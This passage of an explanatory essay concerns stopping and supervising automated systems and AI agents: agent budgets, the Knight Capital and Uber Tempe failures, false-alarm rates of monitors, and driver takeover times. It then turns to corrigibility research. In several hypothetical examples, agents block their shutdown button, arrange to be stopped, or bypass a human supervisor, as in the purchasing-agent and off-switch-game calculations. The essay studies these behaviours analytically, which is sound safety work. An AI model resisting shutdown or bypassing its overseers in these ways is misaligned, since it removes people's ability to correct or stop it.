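Cleaning up can also break a limit. If the agent has already spent its £1,000, a cap on all payments will block the £15 cancellation fee that would save the firm £300. The firm should therefore keep some money in reserve for this. Likewise, the safety margin in a token budget has to cover cleaning up as well as the last call.

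Like aircraft, agents can have reduced modes. Ye and Tan distinguish hard limits, which end a run, from soft ones, which let it continue with reduced performance. They calculate how close an agent is to its tightest limit:

u = max(time used / time allowed, amount used / budget, for each resource)

At u = 0.8, the firm could let the agent finish its current order but start no new ones. At u = 1, the agent halts.

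Another reduced mode stops the agent from making changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It defines each level of autonomy by the tools for reading, the tools for making changes and the checks that the agent can't bypass. At some levels, an agent may draft a change but not apply it. Where agents do apply changes, one safeguard is a canary rollout, which tries the change on a small part of the system first and reverses it if, say, errors increase. The evidence was much stronger for agents that read and diagnose than for those that make changes.

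Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email that someone has read, restore a deleted file that has no backup, or make a published secret private again. A person has to approve such actions first, or the system has to wait briefly so that someone can cancel them. It also helps to do them last. If the agent that switched the office's internet provider had ordered and tested the new connection before cancelling the old contract, stopping at any stage would have left the office online.

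### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital made about four million unwanted share trades in 45 minutes. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the trouble started when a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new system reused Power Peg's old activation signal, which switched it on again. Power Peg was originally able to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. But in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades and didn't retest Power Peg, so the server kept trading.

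Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into trades of more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million.

The account where Knight's unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

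Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made things worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg in the old version on those servers too.

The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second ($6.65 billion over 2,700 seconds). At that rate, a cut-off linked to the $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second. If it had taken ten seconds to work, Knight would have held about $25 million of unwanted positions, and losing the same share of their value, about 7 per cent, would have cost it around $1.7 million. This estimate is rough because the account also held positions from other sources and the trading rate probably varied. A check comparing the orders leaving the system with those coming in would also have exposed the fault, without needing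 a dollar limit.

Stopping Knight's trading system would have been fairly safe, because a system that sends no orders creates no new positions. Some customers would have had to wait or trade elsewhere, and Knight would still have had its existing positions.

US rules already required a cut-off of this kind. The SEC's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past its preset capital limits. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so these firms also need limits that apply before a trade is made.

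### Fifty false stops a day

A cut-off that acts within a second leaves no time to check whether the alarm is real. That is acceptable for an exact dollar limit, which rarely gives a false alarm, but less acceptable for a monitor that assesses whether an action looks wrong.

Suppose a firm's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, one of which is truly out of bounds. The monitor catches 95 per cent of such actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. If every alarm halts an agent, the firm can expect 0.95 correct stops a day and 0.005 × 9,999, or about 50, false ones. The share of stops that are right is

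0.95 / (0.95 + 50) ≈ 1.9 per cent

Catching every bad action would raise the share of correct stops only to 2 per cent, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would raise it to about 16 per cent. For half the stops to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

If a person needs ten minutes to review each stop and restart the agent, the 51 stops take eight and a half hours a day. A reviewer who finds a real problem about once in 54 stops may start approving restarts without checking them. The firm may also switch the monitor off, as Uber did with its test car's emergency braking.

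There are about 53 false stops for each correct one, so halting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a correct stop prevents harm that costs more than about 53 times as much as a false stop. If a false stop costs £20, the harm has to exceed about £1,050. Halting would be worthwhile to prevent a leak of customer data, but not to prevent a doubtful purchase of less than £500.

### Log, slow, ask or halt

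The firm can get better results by matching its response to the evidence. It could log every action and use the first monitor's alarm only to hold an action for a minute while a slower check looks up the relevant records. Suppose this check catches 90 per cent of the bad actions it receives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If it flags an action, software asks a person to review it, and the agent halts only if the person confirms the problem.

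| Response | What triggers it | Times a day | Effect on harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Any action | 10,000 | None |
| Slow | An alarm from the first monitor | 51 | 50 wait a minute |
| Ask | A second alarm from the slower check | 3.4 | 2.5 wait for a person |
| Halt | A person confirms the problem | 0.9 | None, if the person judges correctly |

The person now gets three or four questions a day instead of 51 stops, and about a quarter of the questions concern a real problem. The slower check may do worse, because whatever makes the first monitor flag a harmless action may make the slower check flag it too. If the slower check wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the harmless actions that the first monitor flagged, the person would get about 16 questions a day.

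The second check also misses some bad actions, so the two checks together catch only about 86 per cent. The rest may show up in the log later, in time to reverse some of them. For actions that can't be undone, the firm can skip the second check and ask a person straight away, which brings the share caught back up to 95 per cent for those actions. If a tenth of the alarms concern such actions, the total rises to about eight questions a day. Exact limits such as the £1,000 cap don't need these steps, because software can block a payment over the cap immediately.

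Asking works less well when many questions arrive at once. A reviewer who takes two minutes per question can answer 30 in an hour. If 100 arrive in that hour, 70 will still be waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait more than two more hours. Waymo's cars had this problem in the San Francisco power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, which cars need to contact remote staff, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

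Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current fleet size. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. During the power cut, it eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

A system that asks a user what to do also needs a default for when nobody answers. The purchasing agent can cancel an order if it gets no answer within an hour, but a car waiting at a dark junction needs a default that moves it out of the way.

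## Can a person take over in time?

A person can take control only after working out what is going on. A driver who has been reading for an hour has to work out where she is on the road, and an office manager who gets a question from her AI purchasing agent has to find out what it has been doing all morning.

### From warning to control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 kilometres per hour, or about 36 metres per second, towards roadworks, which are outside its operational design domain. The car must recognize this limit and issue a takeover request, such as a chime and a message on the dashboard. The driver looks up, works out what is happening, decides whether to brake or steer, gets her hands and feet into position and acts. The car then releases the controls. If she doesn't respond, it carries out its own fallback.

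Each step can fail. The driver may miss a silent message. She may see the cones but overlook the motorcycle beside her, or turn the wheel too sharply. If the car releases the controls because her sleeve brushed the wheel, nobody is driving. The hardest failure to design around occurs when the car doesn't detect that it has reached a limit, because then it never issues a request.

### How long drivers take

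*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a takeover request, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the fastest condition people only had to brake at a bright red stop sign, while in the slowest they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

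The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
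| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect.

A slower takeover can be better. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, while some of the fastest to respond braked or steered dangerously hard. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

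A second review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and also found that alerts shortened takeover times. But it associated heavier traffic with faster takeovers, while Zhang and colleagues found slower ones. Heavier traffic may have both effects, since it gives drivers more to check and more reason to hurry.

Averages are also a poor guide to the drivers who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that the averages leave out people who never responded. If one driver in 1,000 fails to respond, a fleet that issues 10,000 requests a day will have ten requests go unanswered. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know they can't get hurt.

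Drivers take longer to regain good control of a car than to put their hands back on the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels well over a kilometre in that time.

### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires the car to keep driving after it issues a takeover request. The car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning its minimum risk manoeuvre, unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure.

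At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop in time if nobody responds, so it has to issue the request at least 520 metres before a limit it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit. If its sensors first detect a fallen load 200 metres ahead, it can't give 10 seconds' notice, because it would reach the load in under 6 seconds. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself to brake or swerve.

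Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but only about a quarter of the time that drivers in Merat's study needed to steady the car. Most drivers will probably have their hands on the wheel by then, though some will still be driving badly.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before she has to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, each within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and at most 15 seconds later it issues a takeover request. If she falls asleep just after a successful check, 55 seconds or more could pass before the car begins to stop.

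When she takes hold of the wheel, the car hands over only if a check of her gaze or head movement confirms that she is attentive. This prevents a handover when a sleeve brushes the wheel, but a camera can't show whether she has understood why the car called her. The car must also switch off any film on its own screen when it issues the request. The takeover studies suggest that the phone in her hand, which the car can't switch off, is a bigger problem.

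The UN's newer rules cover automated driving much more broadly. A UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries still have to put it into their own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, says the draft sets qualitative requirements but no numerical ones.

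A parallel regulation, No. 185, will let participating countries recognize each other's approvals. The six-month objection period in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of the countries.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules separate systems that need a "fallback user" from systems that don't. A system that needs one must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the car to a safe, controlled state if nobody responds. This requirement can account for whether the driver is watching the road or a film, which a fixed 10 seconds doesn't. But each manufacturer has to show how much time is enough.

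### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft are often badly placed to take over. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough. The operator is left with the rest, including situations the designers didn't foresee.

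Automation also takes away the practice that an operator needs for those situations. Operators who run a chemical process by hand every day learn how it responds and always have a rough idea of its current state. If they only supervise it, they gradually lose the skill and have to work out the current state after the alarm has sounded. People also can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most operator training.

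The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a clear case of lost or missing practice. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the co-pilots stalled it. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The pilots had far longer to respond than Regulation 157 gives a driver, but they never worked out what was wrong.

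### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash of March 2018 tests the other part of Bainbridge's argument, which is about watching. The operator was supposed to supervise the car and step in without being asked. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
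|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The car repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The car recognized an emergency but held back its braking for one second, without an alert. |
| 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
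| 0.02 | The operator began to steer. |

Each time the car reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. Even after the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late for someone looking at a phone. An alert at 5.6 seconds might have been early enough, but the car had then classified the pedestrian as a vehicle outside its path, which did not call for an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and react, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

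The operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. It noted that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, much as Bainbridge had argued.

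In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the cause. He argues that her loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without incident. "Inevitable" is too strong, since streaming a show is a choice and not just a lapse of attention. But Uber could have expected some operators to make that choice. Its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

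The crash supports Bainbridge's point about monitoring, but not her point about skills declining without practice. The NTSB ruled out the operator's driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and the operator did not get far enough into the takeover to show whether her skills had declined.

### Taking over from a software agent

A software agent can usually wait for an answer, so a person rarely has to take over within seconds. It is harder for her to understand what the agent has done so far. When ChatGPT agent passes its browser to the user for a login, she needs to know only her password. Taking over a half-finished office move is much harder. If the agent has taken 300 actions in four hours and she spends 20 seconds on each, she needs 100 minutes just to read the record.

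Most people supervise agents by answering much smaller permission requests. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approved 93 per cent of them. Careful readers would have approved just as many if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users weren't reading. A better test would be to insert a few requests that nobody should approve and count how many users approve.

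Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each action towards letting the agent act and stepping in when something looked wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

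These users interrupted more often, which suggests they were watching at least some of what the agent did. But most were probably programmers who could judge its work, and the figures date from early 2026. Someone whose Dot is disputing a phone bill in the background may not look at it until the end of the day.

Agents can also ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. With the same reduction, an office manager who gets 100 requests a day would get 16, and could spend six times as long on each without spending more time overall.

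When an agent does have to hand over, the contents of its message matter a great deal. Suppose the purchasing agent is arranging the office move and reaches its £1,000 cap. "Approve £180 for van hire?" tells the manager almost nothing. A usable handover might read as follows:

- The move is on Friday. Boxes and a driver are booked, and £940 of the £1,000 is spent.
- The van isn't booked. The quote of £180 expires at 5 p.m. today.
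- The driver can be cancelled free of charge until noon tomorrow. The boxes can't be returned.
- Decision needed: raise the cap by £120, or cancel the driver and postpone the move.

The manager can answer that in a minute. She can also check that £940 plus £180 is £120 over the cap. Software should hold any pending orders while she decides, or the situation may change as she reads.

The amounts and deadlines should come from the payment system and the suppliers' confirmations wherever possible, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may write a clear, confident summary that is wrong. It might leave out a second driver that it booked by mistake, and a manager who reads only the summary would have no reason to look for one.

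### Designs without a person in reserve

If people watch badly, respond late and lack practice, handing over to them may be worse than letting the system deal with the problem. Suppose cars face 1,000 situations in which they could request a takeover. If they used their automatic fallback every time, two would crash. If they request a takeover first, 990 drivers respond, but five of them brake or swerve dangerously and crash. The fallback handles the other ten cases, so the total is about five crashes instead of two.

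If the car's fallback were worse and crashed ten times in 1,000, asking the driver first would be better, because that would still lead to only about five crashes. The case for removing the driver therefore depends on how good the fallback is, and a company that does so has to show that the fallback works in every condition where the car may drive.

Driverless taxis already operate without a backup driver, usually with help from remote staff. Remote staff can help with problems that can wait, such as whether to cross a junction where the lights are out, but not with an emergency that leaves about a second to react. In the San Francisco crash, Cruise's staff connected too late to stop the car from moving off again. Remote staff also have to work out what is happening from cameras, so Bainbridge's argument applies to them too.

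The car in the Tempe crash already had a better fallback. It was a Volvo that Uber had modified, and it came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off during tests because Volvo's radar might interfere with its own. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a track test that recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

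After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. This combination makes sense because automatic braking can act within a second, and an attentive person may notice a mistake that the car's software doesn't recognize.

Software agents can have a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that decides on most permission requests in place of the user. In a small test, it missed 17 per cent of real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. It would catch more than a user who approves every request, though perhaps fewer than one who reads each request carefully.

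Regulation 157 lets the driver switch on the system only if she is in her seat and available to take over. A firm could apply the same rule to its purchasing agent. Before cancelling an internet contract or committing to a moving date, the agent could check that the office manager is at work and will be there until the job is finished. If she is about to go on holiday, the agent could wait until she gets back.

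## Would a capable system let itself be stopped?

An agent cooperates with an office manager when it stops because she tells it to, or when it postpones a job until she is back from holiday. Engineers can build some stops that don't need the agent's cooperation, such as a login that expires, but a capable system might find a way around those too. Whether it would try depends on its goals and how its designers set them.

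### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The usual argument is that a system would resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the purchasing agent's only goal is to get the paper and toner delivered by Friday, and it always picks the action most likely to achieve that. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that the manager will switch it off before it finishes. If nothing else can go wrong, blocking the switch would raise its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, so it would block the switch. Almost any other goal that takes time would give the same result.

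Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it further. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, adds that an agent could avoid being stopped without harming anyone, by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people who can switch it off. Even an agent whose goal was human welfare might have a reason to do this if it was sure that its goal was right and that nobody could improve on its decisions.

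Critics doubt how strong the reason to avoid shutdown is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that avoiding shutdown may help with one goal and hurt another. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, considered an agent with randomly chosen desires and concluded that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that an early shutdown, by definition, lowers the chance of achieving any goal that takes time, but concedes that this establishes an incentive without predicting whether the agent will act on it. In the purchasing example, the agent would leave the switch alone if blocking it carried a 20 per cent chance of ruining the order.

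### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* what a system without this incentive would be like. They called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair the measure or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

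Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of penalizing deception and interference with the button. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways of doing so that the penalties didn't cover. The firm's supplier list had the same weakness when the agent could buy gift cards. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that had no reason to search for such gaps.

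To make the question precise, they studied an agent with a shutdown button and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, meaning the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. The shutdown problem is to find a utility function that satisfies five requirements:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
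- It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues used this button as a small test case for correction in general, and didn't expect anyone to fit real systems with this exact design. They found no utility function that met all five requirements.

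### Indifference

A simple design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its work. A shutdown reward of 2 gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. To avoid both incentives, the reward has to match what the agent expects from continuing, even as its prospects change.

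Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a way to keep them equal. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a compensation term:

f(a) = E[normal utility | button not pressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | button pressed, a]

In this formula, a is the agent's earlier action and E is the expected value. With 10 points for finishing and 2 for shutting down, the compensation is 8, so the agent expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any expected points, however few, just to change the chance that someone presses the button.

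Indifference fails when the agent builds something. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button takes slightly more work, so the agent expects 9.99 points from its normal goal instead of 10 if it includes that feature. Without the feature, the machines would keep running after the button is pressed, which the designers score at −1,000. But the compensation rises to cover that whole loss, so the agent still expects 10 points without the feature and leaves it out.

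The compensation can also reward the agent for arranging to be stopped after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press is 10, and the compensation raises its score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to causing damage after bad news, so that somebody would press it.

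Soares and colleagues thought calculating the compensation differently might prevent this second failure. The problem with the building machinery looked harder to fix, because covering the agent's losses is what makes it indifferent.

### Safe interruptibility

A system that learns from experience can also come to avoid being stopped without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns an average of 0.5 points, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers still consider the boxes outside more important.

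To prevent this, the learning method has to ignore the interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The estimate depends on the best next action, even if a person forces the robot to do something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, that Sarsa isn't, and that a small change to Sarsa makes it so.

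These results describe the long run, in which any distortion from the interruptions fades. They also require the robot to keep trying every action, so the designers may have to let some interruptions fail early in training, with the chance that each one works rising towards 100 per cent. That would be a drawback in an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same can be done for policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly and which developers usually use to train language models by reward.

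### The off-switch game

Indifference treats the press of a button as an event to be neutralized. But when a person presses it, she usually has a reason, and a system that is trying to help her could learn from that. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a simple model. An agent is considering an action whose value to a person is U. She knows U, but the agent knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

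- It can act without asking, which is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let her decide. If she judges correctly, she allows it when U is positive and switches the agent off when U is negative, so this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the better of the other two options:

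E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be positive or negative. The agent leaves its off switch working because the person's decision contains information the agent lacks.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order that is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the manager never makes a mistake, asking her has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she blocks the order if it is bad.

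Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the order is good or bad. A formula from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gives the value of asking her as

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This exceeds 7 only when e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. A manager who is wrong a fifth of the time would give this agent a reason to bypass her, even though its only aim is to serve the firm.

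In this example, the agent has more reason to act without asking if its supervisor is overcautious than if she approves everything. If she approves every order without reading it, asking is worth 7, the same as acting alone. If she never approves a bad order but refuses a quarter of the good ones, asking is worth only 6.75.

A more confident agent has less reason to defer. If it thinks the order is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only if she is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. This reluctance to defer may be right for some systems, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the same calculation would lead a wrongly confident agent to bypass a competent adult.

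Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Asking gains at most 2 points in the first example, so if the manager's time and trouble in answering outweigh that gain, the agent does better by acting alone. Another assumption is that the agent can learn about U only from her. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

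Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. An agent can be unsure what people want and still have the wrong method of finding out. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and who assume they can simply express their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. Without doubting that instruction, the agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

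### When neither side knows everything

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows exactly how good the action is, but the office manager usually doesn't, especially after the agent has worked alone all morning. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

In one of their examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has received is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, compared with 0 for not running it.

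| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average over both versions is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy has the assistant bypass her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and both have the same aim.

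The assistant can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Surprisingly, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. Limited communication can have the same effect. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, because she can then make every decision herself. In the example, one extra word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough, but a complete report after 300 actions in an office move would be much longer.

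### Preferences with gaps

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of the difficulty. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes the other half of his argument, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

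Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not the interference itself. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing could be harmful, as in the off-switch game. This objection answers Thornley only if the agent respects people's wishes, which designers can't yet guarantee.

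Thornley's own proposal is to build agents whose preferences have gaps. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Leeds and a job in Lyon. If the two were exactly tied, an extra £1 a year in Lyon would make her prefer Lyon, but if she can't rank them, she would still have no preference. Thornley wants an agent to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. The purchasing agent would then prefer four completed orders to three in a one-hour run, but would have no preference between three orders in one hour and ten in two. Unlike the indifferent agent, it needs no compensation term to keep the options balanced. The usual argument for shutdown avoidance also doesn't apply to it, since Clark acknowledges that the argument covers only agents that can rank every pair of outcomes.

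Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. By pressing a button, an agent could make the game last longer. They rewarded the agents for choosing each length of game equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in the length chosen. To measure whether an agent favoured one length, they used

neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

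where Pr(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and coins.

The drawback, according to Thorstad, is that the agent ignores good reasons to keep working. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten. An ordinary agent chooses the long game. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time and averages 5.5 coins, yet it gets the highest possible usefulness score because the scoring compares it only with the best result for each length. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

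Some of this loss is intended, since an agent that doesn't favor longer runs gives up some of their benefits. The firm could recover part of it by setting the length of each run itself. But a neutral agent still presses the button half the time when pressing has no downside, so it doesn't reliably let the game end. Collecting coins on a grid is also much simpler than handling suppliers, deadlines and a manager who may change her mind.

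### Ranking safety above the task

Another approach is to give the agent several goals and rank obedience above its work. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for a person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
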